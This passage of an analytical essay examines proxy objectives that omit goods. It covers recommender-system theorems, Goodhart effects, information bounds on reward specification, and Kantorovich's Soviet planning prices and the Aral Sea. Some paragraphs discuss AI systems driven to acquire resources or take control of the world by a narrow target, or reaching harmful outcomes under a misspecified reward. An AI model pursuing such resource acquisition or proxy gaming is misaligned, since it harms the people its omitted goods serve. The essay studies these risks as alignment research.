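Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the ratio on the left the sensitivity of attribute i, and describe it as how much people care about the attribute in the current state. It measures the utility people would get from one more unit of resources spent entirely on that attribute. Here λ is people's shadow price, which need not equal the planner's. If two sensitivities differed, people could gain by moving resources from the attribute with the lower sensitivity to the one with the higher. Conversely, when U is concave and C is convex, a state that uses all the resources and has equal sensitivities is the best one.

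In the recommender example, U is the sum of the four attributes. The best plan for people sets each attribute at 5, where every sensitivity is 1/10. In the planner's plan, the sensitivity is 1/14 for revenue and engagement quality and 1/2 for diversity and well-being. A unit of resources would therefore do people seven times as much good in diversity as in revenue. The planner has no reason to move resources from revenue to diversity, because diversity's sensitivity is zero at every level when calculated from Ũ.

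### Listed goods can disappear too

In a linear program, a good can end at zero even if the objective includes it. If a best plan exists, at least one best plan uses no more activities than there are constraints. For example, a planner allocating only land and water among a thousand possible crops needs to grow at most two.

To see why, take a best plan that uses three activities and two resources. Some combination of increases and decreases in the activities leaves the use of both resources unchanged, because the planner can adjust three levels and has only two totals to hold fixed. This combination must also leave the plan's value unchanged. If it raised the value, the plan would not be the best one, and if it lowered the value, the opposite combination would raise it. The planner can therefore keep adjusting in the same direction, without lowering the plan's value, until one of the activities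 reaches zero. The same step works whenever the activities outnumber the constraints.

For example, suppose the planner can also plant orchards, and each unit of orchard takes 1 unit of land and 2 of water. Two units of orchard then use the same land and water as one unit of grain plus one of computing. If the objective gives a unit of orchard a weight of 2.5, both combinations are worth 5, so the planner can use all three activities but needs only two. At a weight of 2.4, a unit of orchard is worth less than its opportunity cost of 2.5, and the planner plants none. At 2.6, the best plan is 80 units of orchard, 20 of grain and no computing, worth 248 in total.

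A footnote to *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, links Russell's remark to the fundamental theorem of linear programming and describes extreme values as certain when the objective is linear and the set of possible plans is a convex polygon. This is too strong, because the theorem guarantees only that at least one best plan lies at a corner of that set, and a corner can have intermediate values. The plan of 60 grain and 40 computing is a corner, but neither quantity is at its limit, since grain can range from 0 to 100 and computing from 0 to 60. An omitted variable that uses no scarce resource can take any value in a best plan.

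The count of activities also depends on proportional returns. The recommender has a single cost limit, but the best plan for people includes all four attributes because the marginal cost of each one rises as it grows. Rising marginal costs can keep many listed goods in a plan, but they do not stop the planner from using up an omitted good, because the exchange argument works for any continuous, strictly increasing cost function.

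### When the premises fail

The planner gives up an omitted good only if doing so frees a resource that a listed good can use. For example, a dry heath takes up land but no water. At the original shadow prices, keeping a unit of heath lowers the planner's objective by 1.5, so the planner clears it. When computing adds 7 to the objective instead of 3, 40 units of land lie idle, and the planner has no reason to clear a heath of up to 40 units. It also has no reason to look after the heath, and might store rubble on it.

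The same premise doesn't hold for the lake either, because polluting it frees no land or water. The salt stops at 40 units because computing does. If the water supply rose to 300 units, computing would rise to 100, and the salt would rise with it. The damage to the lake depends on how far computing expands, and the lake reaches its floor only if it is too small to absorb the resulting salt.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the planner always wants more of what its objective lists. If the planner counts any result above 200 as no better than 200, it can leave the wetland alone, because it can reach 200 with the whole wetland in place. With a target of 220, it would have to clear 10 units.

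Chance makes such targets less reassuring. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tests Russell's remark on an AI system that runs a factory and has the objective −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets produced. This is highest at exactly 15 widgets. Because output varies with events, the expected value is

−Var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²,

where E(v) is the average output and Var(v) its variance. Running the factory in the ordinary way can bring the average to 15 and the second term to zero. The system can still improve the first term by making output steadier, for instance with spare capacity or control over its suppliers. If output is 10 or 20 with equal probability, the variance is 25. Narrowing the range to 14 and 16 reduces it to 1.

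The post concludes that even a modest target gives an AI system an incentive to take control of the world. The formula alone supports a weaker conclusion. The system can gain at most its initial variance, and the remaining gain shrinks as output becomes steadier, so even a small charge for extra resources could stop it early. Without such a charge, the system has a reason to keep acquiring resources as long as output fluctuates. For example, a planner with a target of 200 and unreliable harvests would have a reason to clear some wetland as a reserve.

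If a listed good depends on the omitted one, the cost function no longer rises everywhere in sₖ. With too little meadow, for example, each unit of buckwheat takes twice as much land and water, so the planner stops ploughing while the meadow is still above the floor. If the meadow's benefit tapers off smoothly, ∂C/∂sₖ and the shadow price of the floor are both zero at that point.

The exchange argument also assumes that conversion is free, but draining the wetland has a cost. Suppose the first unit costs 0.2 to drain, the second 0.4, and so on. The planner drains 10 units, the last of which just breaks even, and leaves the other 10. Those are safe only at current prices and costs. When computing adds 7, a drained unit is worth 7/3, which is enough to cover the cost of draining an eleventh. If a machine halved the cost of draining, the planner would drain all 20 at the original prices. If the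 planner pays for draining once but receives the 2 every year, it recovers the cost of even the twentieth unit, which is 4, in two years.

Theorem 1 describes where a process ends, but many planners stop before then. Neth stresses that we cannot infer how fast the process moves without further assumptions about its route. A planner that takes the largest gain first will clear a unit of wetland, which gains it 2, before a unit of dry heath, which gains it 1.5. A planner that ignores gains of 1 per cent or less will leave the wetland alone if it considers one unit at a time, because clearing the first unit adds only 2 to 200. It will drain the wetland if it considers the whole area at once. If nothing stops an omitted attribute from falling, the listed ones may be able to rise for ever, in which case the process never settles and the theorem does not apply.

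In a convex problem, the floor's shadow price, μₖ, limits how much of the good an imperfect planner can leave. Keeping an amount e above the floor lowers the planner's value by at least μₖe, so a planner within η of its best value can leave at most η/μₖ above the floor. In the example, a planner that reaches 230 out of a possible 240 can leave no more than 5 units of wetland. When the shadow price is small, the limit is weak, and a nearly optimal planner could still leave much of the good. With floors at zero, the recommender could keep diversity at 1 and lose only about 0.07 from a best value of 14.14.

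### Paying people for part of their work

Employers face a similar problem when they can measure only some of what a worker does. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks. Social Science Space gives the example of a school that rewards teachers for high test scores, which may draw their effort away from developing creativity, which is harder to measure. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016), which awarded Bengt Holmström and Oliver Hart that year's economics prize, used the example of a manager whose bonus depends on short-term cash flow and who neglects the company's long-term health.

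A small version of the model shows when this happens. Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours a week on test preparation and t₂ on creative work. She enjoys both, but the hours are tiring, and time spent on either task makes the other more tiring. The school pays a bonus that works out at α for each hour of test preparation, and she chooses her hours to maximize

(6 + α)t₁ + 6t₂ − ½t₁² − ½t₂² − ½t₁t₂.

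At her best choice, t₁ + ½t₂ = 6 + α and t₂ + ½t₁ = 6, provided neither number of hours is negative.

| Bonus per hour | Test preparation | Creative work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 6 | 12 hours | 0 hours |

The teacher works longer as the bonus rises, but her creative work falls to its floor because the two tasks compete through the last term of her objective. Without that term, she would spend 6 hours on creative work whatever the bonus. If test preparation instead made creative work easier, the term would have a plus sign, and a bonus of 3 would raise her creative work from 12 hours to 14.

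Holmstrom and Milgrom could therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even in jobs where they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to pay. A school that values creativity enough may do better by offering no bonus and letting the teacher divide her time as she likes.

This works because the teacher's own objective gives creative work a direct weight of 6. A teacher who cared about neither task would do no creative work at any bonus, and no test preparation on a fixed wage. A planner whose objective omits creative work is in the same position. A smaller reward for test scores leads it to do less test preparation but gives it no reason to do more creative work.

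## When does using up omitted goods make the outcome worse?

The planner clears the wetland whether a standing unit is worth 1 or 3 to people. They gain overall if it is worth 1 and lose if it is worth 3. So we can't tell whether people are worse off just from finding an omitted good at its floor.

Every unit of wetland has the same opportunity cost, so the planner either helps people with every unit it clears or harms them with every unit. When costs rise or returns diminish, clearing the first units can help people while clearing later ones harms them.

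### Gains that turn into losses

In the recommender example, people's utility is the sum of four attributes, which compete because the sum of their squares is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the system starts with a chronological or random ranking, which leaves diversity and well-being high. Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7, revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and no attribute can fall below zero. The planner counts only revenue and engagement quality, and moves resources to them evenly.

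| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Planner's objective | People's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

No feasible plan gives people more than 20. The planner goes past the plan that gives them 20 because its objective is still rising, and it stops only when diversity and well-being reach zero.

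At the start, the sensitivity of revenue is 1/2 and that of diversity is 1/14, so moving resources from diversity to revenue helps people. Once revenue reaches 7 and diversity falls to 1, the sensitivities are reversed, and the same move harms people. In the last stage of the table, diversity and well-being lose a combined 2, while revenue and engagement quality gain 0.14.

Whether 14.14 is a bad result depends on what it is compared with. It is below the best attainable total of 20 and below the starting total of 16. But if all four attributes had started at 3, for a total of 12, people would be better off with the planner than without it. The conditions researchers have proposed for harm differ mainly in which comparison they use.

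### Arbitrarily bad outcomes

The most drastic result is Theorem 2 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, which concerns outcomes worse than any level one cares to name. For a chosen level of utility u, they call optimization u-costly if every route by which the planner's objective approaches its highest attainable value eventually takes people's utility to u or below. (If the objective only returns close to that value from time to time, utility has to keep dipping to u or below.)

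The theorem requires the set of states that are both within the resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, and acceptable, U(s) ≥ u, to be compact for every u. A compact set is bounded and includes its own edges. This set includes its edges because U and C are continuous, so it only has to be bounded. Boundedness means that nobody can keep raising or lowering an attribute forever without either running out of resources or pushing utility below u. The floors bᵢ are not part of this condition.

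According to Theorem 2, the condition holds if and only if the following is true for every u, every omitted attribute k, and every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that leaves out at least one attribute: there is some level B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the floor of k is below B. The proof that compactness leads to harm extends the exchange argument:

1. Among the affordable states that people rate at u or higher, take the one with the highest value of the proxy. Compactness guarantees that it exists. (If no such state respects the floors, there is nothing to prove.)
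2. From there, lower attribute k slightly and use the resources to raise a listed attribute. The proxy rises. The planner can take this step if the floor of k is low enough.
3. The highest attainable value of the proxy is therefore above anything available in states that people rate at u or higher. A planner that gets close enough to it must have left those states.

In an example from Neth, a state has two attributes, x and y, and is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. People's utility is x + y, but the planner maximizes only x. The planner can be viewed as dividing up to 20 units of a resource between two goods, in amounts 2ˣ and 2ʸ, so people's utility rises by 1 each time the amount of either good doubles. Neither x nor y can exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32, so both must be above u − 4.32 in any feasible state with utility of at least u. The set of such states is therefore bounded, and Theorem 2 applies.

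| Floor of y | Final x | People's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −4 | 4.32 | 0.32 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Lowering the floor on y from 0 to −10 lets the planner add about 0.07 to x by giving up 10 units of y. If the floor is low enough, people's utility can fall below any given level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the recommender example meets the theorem's conditions, but the theorem requires a cost function that rises with every attribute at every level, and a sum of squares falls as an attribute rises from −1 to 0. Even if the designers allowed negative diversity, the planner would stop at zero because going further would use up resources. The total would stay at 14.14 however low the floors were, so the example shows only a limited loss compared with a good starting point.

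Proposition 1 in the same paper gives three conditions that together guarantee compactness:

1. The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero.
2. U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
3. The marginal cost of every attribute stays above some fixed positive number.

Under these conditions, a planner that keeps raising some attributes has to keep lowering others. It moves resources towards attributes where they benefit people less and less. Past some point, each unit it moves makes people worse off by at least a fixed amount, and if the attributes have no lower limits, it can keep moving units forever.

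For example, suppose a planner has 4 units of resources, each unit of either attribute requires 1 unit of resources, and U = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂). The best plan provides 2 units of each attribute and gives a utility of −0.27. A planner that counts only s₁ lowers utility to −1.02 if the floor of s₂ is 0, and to −20.1 if the floor is −3. The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Neth's example violates the third, because the marginal cost of y tends to zero as y falls, but its set is still compact.

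Compactness fails if people would accept some exchange without limit. In Neth's example, x + y ≤ 5 and people's utility is x + 2y. Giving up 2 units of x for 1 of y leaves utility unchanged and frees resources, so the exchange can be repeated forever. A planner that maximizes y then also maximizes people's utility, wherever the floors are. A planner that maximizes x still does harm. With floors at zero, it reaches a utility of 5 when 10 is available. So a failure of compactness guarantees only that some proxy avoids the harm the theorem predicts.

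### Worse than the best plan, or worse than today?

Neth has two objections to explaining harm by compactness. One is that the theorem applies only if floors are low enough, and they may not be. In his example, the floor of y is 0. A planner that starts at (3, 3) lowers people's utility from 6 to about 4.25, while one that starts at (2, 2) raises it from 4 to the same 4.25. The set is compact in both cases. People who start at (2, 2) would lose only if y could fall below about −0.26.

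Most physical quantities cannot fall below zero, so in practice the harm depends on how bad it is to run out. Running out of drinking water is a disaster, while using up a wetland worth 3 a unit is a loss of 60. Theorem 2 does not distinguish between these cases.

Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. If utility can never fall below m, every affordable state has a utility of at least m, and the set of affordable states is unbounded because one can always use fewer resources. Neth replaces x + y in his example with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks the states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, although the planner's behavior and people's ranking of the results don't change.

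Theorem 2 is about arbitrarily low utility, so it cannot cover a utility function with a lower limit. This objection is a reason not to treat the theorem as a general account of harm, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Neth proposes two conditions that give a weaker conclusion, which is more useful for everyday decisions.

Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state that is best for people, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. A planner that maximizes its proxy puts every omitted attribute at its floor, so its plan cannot be best for people when Minimal Balance holds. The wetland example satisfies Minimal Balance if the wetland is worth 3 a unit, but not if it is worth 1.

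Neth supports the condition by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. A reasonable settlement would give something to the people the proxy does not represent. The comparison is less convincing for a single good that uses a lot of resources and does little for people. But only one omitted good has to deserve some resources, so the condition becomes easier to meet as the objective leaves out more goods.

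Minimal Balance is independent of compactness. Suppose x uses eight times as much of the limit as before, so that the constraint is 2^(x+3) + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and people's utility is x + 2y. With floors at zero, the feasible set is compact, but the best plan for people sets x to zero, so a planner that counts only y also chooses it.

Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is now above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present state. Optimizing the proxy fully then makes people worse off than doing nothing. The condition holds at (3, 3), where the present state is worth 6 and the best state with y at zero is worth 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

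The recommender example shows that harm can occur without Actual Balance. If either diversity or well-being alone were at zero, the other three attributes could each be about 5.77, for a total of 17.3, which is better than the starting total of 16. The loss comes from putting both at zero, which lowers the best possible total to 14.14. A weaker condition would cover this case, which requires the present state to be better than every feasible state in which all the omitted attributes are at their floors.

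Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the present state of the world is usually somewhat balanced, often for reasons we don't fully know. This is a judgement about particular situations. Once we grant that a good at its floor would leave us worse off than today, we have little left to prove except that the planner will reduce the good to that floor. The condition is still helpful because people can sometimes judge that losing all of a good would be unacceptable without being able to say what one unit is worth.

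Balance also requires less precise information about utility than compactness does. Actual Balance depends only on how people rank states, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Multiplying utility by a positive number or adding a constant preserves compactness, but some other changes that keep the ranking do not.

Measuring the damage requires numbers. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the utility of the best plan minus the utility of the planner's plan, and actual proxy loss as the utility of the present state minus the utility of the planner's plan. In the wetland rows below, the present state has the whole wetland intact and 40 units each of grain and computing.

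| Example | Present | Best | Planner's plan | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y, from (3, 3) | 6 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.4 | 1.75 |
| x and y, from (2, 2) | 4 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.4 | −0.25 |
| Recommender | 16 | 20 | 14.14 | 5.86 | 1.86 |
| Wetland worth 3 a unit | 260 | 260 | 240 | 20 | 20 |
| Wetland worth 1 a unit | 220 | 240 | 240 | 0 | −20 |

Ideal loss is the most that someone could gain by replacing the proxy with a perfect objective. If the effort of working out and maximizing people's real utility in the recommender outweighed the gain of 5.86, the designers would do better to keep the proxy. They might do better still to use neither objective, since the actual loss is positive.

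### Too little information about what people want

A proxy that omits no attribute can still fail by ranking some terrible outcome too highly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a planner that knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They call the objective consequentialist because the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the planner brought it about. The true reward of every outcome lies between −1 and 1.

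The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or what people want. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward from a capable planner that pursues a reward function chosen without any such information.

In their example, an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot's joints, and the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. If a superintelligent robot instead maximizes the output of an untrained network that scores camera images, it may rearrange the world to produce images that nobody wants. In the cases that concern them, V̄ is therefore close to zero and V₀ is well above it.

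Performance counts as catastrophic if the expected true reward is below a threshold V†, which can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the primordial baseline. This definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic", because if V† equals V₀, it includes performance only slightly worse than that of an uninformed policy.

The main result is a lower limit on how much information a proxy r̂ must contain about the true reward r⋆ if performance is to reach V†:

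I(r⋆; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the mutual information, measured in bits. A designer who describes people's preferences in a message of fixed length has to send at least this many bits. On the right, p measures attainability. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which a planner that knows the environment could bring it about, and average this over the possible environments. The largest such average is p. The function d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no chances:

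d(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

A special case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer must choose the proxy before knowing which one. If the designer has no information about the rewards, the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group has only a 1% chance of being safe.

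To guarantee a safe result, the designer must rank a safe outcome first in every group. That takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per group and about 6,600 bits in total, even though 999 of the groups will never matter. If a 50 per cent chance of safety is enough, the minimum is 2.3 bits per group, or 2,300 in total. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, which needs a safe alternative for each way the first choices might be impossible.

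The number of bits needed in practice depends on figures that nobody has measured. In the special case, if attainability were one in a million, a 50 per cent chance of safety would take at least 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so a designer who relied only on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them, which would make for a large but not impossible survey.

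The paper gets much larger amounts for a coding agent that runs software for a business. An outcome there is a whole history of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But d depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one. For d to reach terabytes per outcome, only around one in 2^n outcomes could be safe, with n in the trillions. This is conceivable for long histories, because almost every random sequence of log entries is nonsense, but it is a strong assumption.

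The result also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about another blackout a minute later. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells and giving every outcome in a cell the same reward. The same limit then holds, with p now measuring how attainable the most attainable cell is. They argue that p may be no larger than before, assuming the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable.

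This step is open to doubt because a planner can usually reach a broad cell, such as "the power stays on all year", in many ways, so if one history is impossible, another may still be possible. If a planner could reach some cell in half of all environments, 1/p would be at most 2 instead of a million or more.

The resource model and Marklund and colleagues' model make very different assumptions. In the resource model, more of any attribute is always better, so knowing about one state tells us a lot about others, and harm comes from moving resources away from goods that the proxy omits. Marklund and colleagues' model has no resources, and its proxy can score every outcome. Harm comes from outcomes that the proxy ranks wrongly, which a more capable planner is more likely to reach. Their model also assumes that how desirable an outcome is gives no clue to whether it is attainable.

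Their limit hardly matters for the wetland, because a designer can save all 20 units just by telling the planner that each is worth 3. It matters more when there are too many possible failures to list.

In both models, limited optimization can be better than either none or a great deal. The recommender benefits people most if it stops at 5 of each attribute. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can send, limited optimization of some proxy does better than V₀. Their proof assumes that the best uninformed policies don't always turn out equally well.

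### Speed, the short run and probability

These results don't determine what happens on the way to the final plan. In the table at the start of this section, the recommender takes people's total from 16 up to 20 and then down to 14.14. It could instead cut diversity and well-being to zero before raising anything else, which would take the total from 16 down to 2 and then up to 14.14. Both routes end at the same plan, and the theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow both.

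A related model does give rates, but only for gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a language model that chooses among possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The designer supplies M comparisons between pairs of responses. A budget K limits how far the choices can move from those of an initial policy, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a share p of the responses suits any given request, the expected gain over the initial policy is at most

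σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The gain grows very slowly with data. If every response suits every request and K is not the limit, doubling this maximum takes an increase from a thousand comparisons to several trillion.

In experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Their formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance. However, in their theoretical model, a planner that follows a completely uninformative proxy gets an average response, as the initial policy does. Marklund and colleagues' two baselines are therefore equal in this model, so the formula cannot show how quickly a bad proxy makes the outcome worse than it was initially.

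Other work treats the error in a measure as random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of optimizing a measure depends on how likely very large errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the pattern: further optimization becomes useless, then harmful, as large errors become more common relative to the variation in the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the measure gradually loses its connection with the goal but the goal still reaches its highest value.

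Suppose the true values of possible plans are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The planner scores most plans correctly but overrates one in a thousand by a random amount of up to 1,000. If it compares ten plans, it will probably find no faulty scores, and the plan it picks will be worth about 9 on average. If it compares ten thousand, about ten scores will be faulty, and it will pick a plan with one of the largest errors, worth only a little over 5 on average. Predicting this drop requires knowing how often very large errors occur, but a designer who has checked a hundred plans has probably not seen one.

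The theorems also don't establish how likely their conditions are to hold in a real case. Neth suggests two ways to include chance in the resource model. One is to assign probabilities to the planner's possible routes, which he leaves for later work. The other is to let each attribute stand for its expected level, and his results still hold if we do this. But then utility can depend only on the expected levels, and people often care about how risks combine. For example, if two towns each have a 1 per cent chance of losing their water, their expected supply is the same whether the failures would happen together or separately, but one town could help the other only if they happened separately.

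## What did Soviet planning show about prices inside a plan?

The theorems about omitted goods concern hypothetical planners, but from the late 1920s the Soviet Union tried to run a whole economy by plan. Kantorovich discovered that an optimal plan comes with prices while helping a Soviet wood trust schedule its machines. His government mostly declined to use those prices. It also drained much of the Aral Sea to water cotton. Kantorovich's prices would have corrected one of the two mistakes behind that loss, but not the other.

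### The Plywood Trust

In 1937 or 1938, engineers from the laboratory of the Plywood Trust brought Kantorovich a problem. *L. V. Kantorovich* (Gardner, 1990) gives the earlier date, and *Programming the USSR* (Boldyrev and Düppe, 2020) gives the later one. The Trust had eight machines for peeling wood into thin sheets, and five kinds of material to peel. Each machine peeled some materials faster than others. Machine 6 could peel 13.5 units of the fourth material in the time it took to peel 3 units of the first. The engineers wanted as much output as possible, with the five materials making up 10, 12, 28, 36 and 14 per cent of it.

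Two of the machines were identical, so Kantorovich treated them as one machine of double capacity. Uchoa and Sadykov (2024), in *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)*, describe the result as a linear program with 36 variables and 12 constraints. The variables are the time that each of seven machines spends on each of five materials, plus the total output. Each machine's time has one constraint, as does each material's share.

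Kantorovich published his method in a 1939 booklet, which appeared in English as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960). He attached a number to each material and gave each machine the material for which its output, multiplied by that number, was largest. If this produced too little of some material, he raised that material's number and tried again. A colleague, A. I. Iudin, worked through the plywood case by hand. Gardner counts seven rounds and gives the final numbers, rounded here:

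| Material | Required share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.368 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.229 |
| 3 | 28% | 0.184 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.123 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.097 |

A unit of the first material is worth 3 units of the fourth. Machine 3 can peel either 5 units of the first or 14.8 of the fourth. Since 5 units of the first are worth 15 of the fourth, it should not work on the fourth. Machine 6 can peel 3 units of the first, which are worth only 9 of the fourth. That is less than it can peel of the fourth directly, so it should peel the fourth.

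The machines also get values, although the engineers' question did not mention prices, costs or profits. A day in which machine 6 peels 13.5 units of the fourth material is worth about 1.66 on this scale, and a unit of output in the required mix is worth about 0.17. At the margin, extra time on machine 6 therefore gives the Trust about 9.5 more units of mixed output per day of machine time.

Kantorovich called these numbers "resolving multipliers". In an appendix to the booklet, he explained that they are also "indices of equivalence", which show how much of one part is worth giving up for another. He noted that two groups of machines with different equivalence ratios for the same two parts may produce more in total by exchanging some of their work. He did not call the multipliers prices, but Uchoa and Sadykov write that he had always understood them as prices and tried to disguise this.

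In the United States, Koopmans came to the same ideas while working on transport. He dates his first memorandum to 1942 and his articles to 1949 and 1951. George Dantzig and others developed the general linear model after the US Air Force needed help with scheduling, and Dantzig supplied the simplex method. After reading one of Kantorovich's papers, Koopmans wrote to him in November 1956 that it had partly paralleled the American work and to a greater extent anticipated it. The two men shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1975. Gardner qualifies Kantorovich's priority, noting that before Kantorovich gave up economics in 1943, he had found neither the general duality theorem nor a procedure guaranteed to solve every linear program.

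### What "objectively determined" meant

In a 1959 book, Kantorovich renamed the multipliers "objectively determined valuations". Gardner thinks Kantorovich's reasons were mainly political. "Objectively determined" distanced the numbers from Western theories that based value on people's subjective wants, and "valuations" distinguished them from "value" in Marx's sense. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) gave a milder explanation, that the new name reflected the economic meaning of what had begun as a device for finding solutions.

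The valuations are objective in that two people with the same targets, technology and resources will calculate the same ones, apart from ties. But different targets give different valuations. Gardner illustrates the method with two machines and two types of wood. The first machine can peel 10 units of either type, and the second can peel 20 of type 1 or 40 of type 2. The first two rows below are his cases, and the third applies the same reasoning to another mix.

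| Required mix, type 1 to type 2 | Best output | Worth of a unit of type 1, in units of type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 20 and 20 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 | 10 and 40 | Anything from 1 to 2 |
| 1 to 9 | 5 and 45 | 1 |

The machines are the same in every row, so type 1 wood loses half its value only because whoever set the target wanted less of it.

In 1939, Kantorovich took the state's targets as given. The booklet's introduction contrasts capitalist firms, which choose their products for profit, with Soviet enterprises, whose basic task was to fulfil and overfulfil their part of the state plan. Koopmans likewise summarized the 1959 book as showing how socialist planning could best reach a goal "set by the planning body". By 1975, Kantorovich was more willing to discuss the goal itself. He said economists could model industrial production better than what consumers want, which made it hard to choose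 the right objective.

### Why the valuations gave offence

In 1942 Kantorovich finished a long manuscript on applying his method to the whole Soviet economy, and it went to Gosplan, the state planning agency. He later recalled that at a meeting there, the statistician Boris Yastremskii told him that the person who talked about an optimum was "the fascist Pareto", the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. In 1944 Vladimir Starovsky, the head of Gosplan's statistical agency, wrote that Gosplan could not use the proposals in practice. Kantorovich had already abandoned economics out of fear for his safety, and he did not press the matter again until after Stalin's death.

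The main dispute was about labour. In the official theory, the value of a good depends entirely on the labour needed to produce it. Nobody makes the water in a river, so on this theory it has no value, however scarce it is. But in the land and water example, a unit of land is worth 1.5 and a unit of water 0.5, even though the problem doesn't mention labour. Uchoa and Sadykov point out that some of Kantorovich's models did include labour, but only as one more resource alongside raw materials, machines and energy. In such a model, labour too can have a price of zero if the plan leaves some workers idle.

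Uchoa and Sadykov remark that the Marxists at Gosplan "were not crazy". These Marxists had correctly noticed that a multiplier measures what one more unit of a good would add, which is how the rival marginalist school defines value. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov later defended Kantorovich by arguing that the resemblance came from the shared mathematics and did not undermine Marxism. Kantorovich never rejected the labour theory, and proposed using an optimal plan to measure the "socially necessary" labour on which Marx had based value.

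Gosplan's economists also had practical objections. When Kantorovich's allies tried again in 1954, Starovsky and a colleague replied that a national calculation would need far too much information and computation. Boldyrev and Düppe compare this to Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning in the West. Starovsky and his colleague did accept Kantorovich's methods for transport and for cutting materials, but only at the level of a province, a locality or an industry.

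The two theories of value differed most in practice over natural resources. According to Gardner, Kantorovich calculated multipliers for land, water and forests, which planners had treated as free, and he regarded the adoption of this reform as one of his greatest successes. In his Nobel lecture, Kantorovich recalled disputes over whether land should carry a rent in a country where it belonged to everyone.

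The idea was already present in 1939. One chapter of the booklet asks how to divide plots of land among crops so as to get the largest harvest in the proportions the plan requires. If some of the land is irrigated, Kantorovich adds a limit: the water used on all the plots together cannot exceed the capacity of the source. His method for such problems gives the limited resource a multiplier, μ. Each plot should then grow the crop for which

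(multiplier of the crop × yield) − μ × (water used)

is largest. So the planner charges every field for its water, although no money need change hands. In a small worked example of a problem with this structure, the limit on the resource reduces the best output from 70.8 to 69.6.

### The Aral Sea

As a student, Kantorovich spent the summer of 1929 interning at the Water Board in Tashkent, where he worked out averages with pencil and paper. Tashkent is in the basin of the Syr Darya, which together with the Amu Darya feeds the Aral Sea. The sea has no outlet, so its size depends on how much water the two rivers bring and how much evaporates.

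Soviet governments carried out river schemes in Central Asia from the 1930s to the 1970s. Tolmazin (1988), in *Trends in Soviet Policies for Developing Water Resources*, describes a vast programme that began in 1964 and 1965 to extend irrigation across the south of the country. After 1974, the government cut the programme back as it moved money and machinery to farming in central Russia.

By then the sea was shrinking fast. The geographer Philip Micklin reported in *Science* in 1988 that between 1960 and 1987 its level fell by almost 13 metres, its area from about 68,000 to 41,000 square kilometres, and its volume from about 1,090 to 370 cubic kilometres. Of 24 native fish species, 20 had disappeared. The commercial catch fell from 48,000 tonnes in 1957 to zero by the early 1980s.

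Tolmazin, a marine scientist whose account is openly hostile to the Soviet leadership, blames both the canals and the official theory that certain natural resources, including the flow of rivers, were inexhaustible. He writes that experts began to assess the damage this belief had done only in the 1970s, and that it was still used to justify unrestricted irrigation until shortly before 1988. If he is right, Kantorovich's success in putting a price on natural resources had done little to restrain the irrigators.

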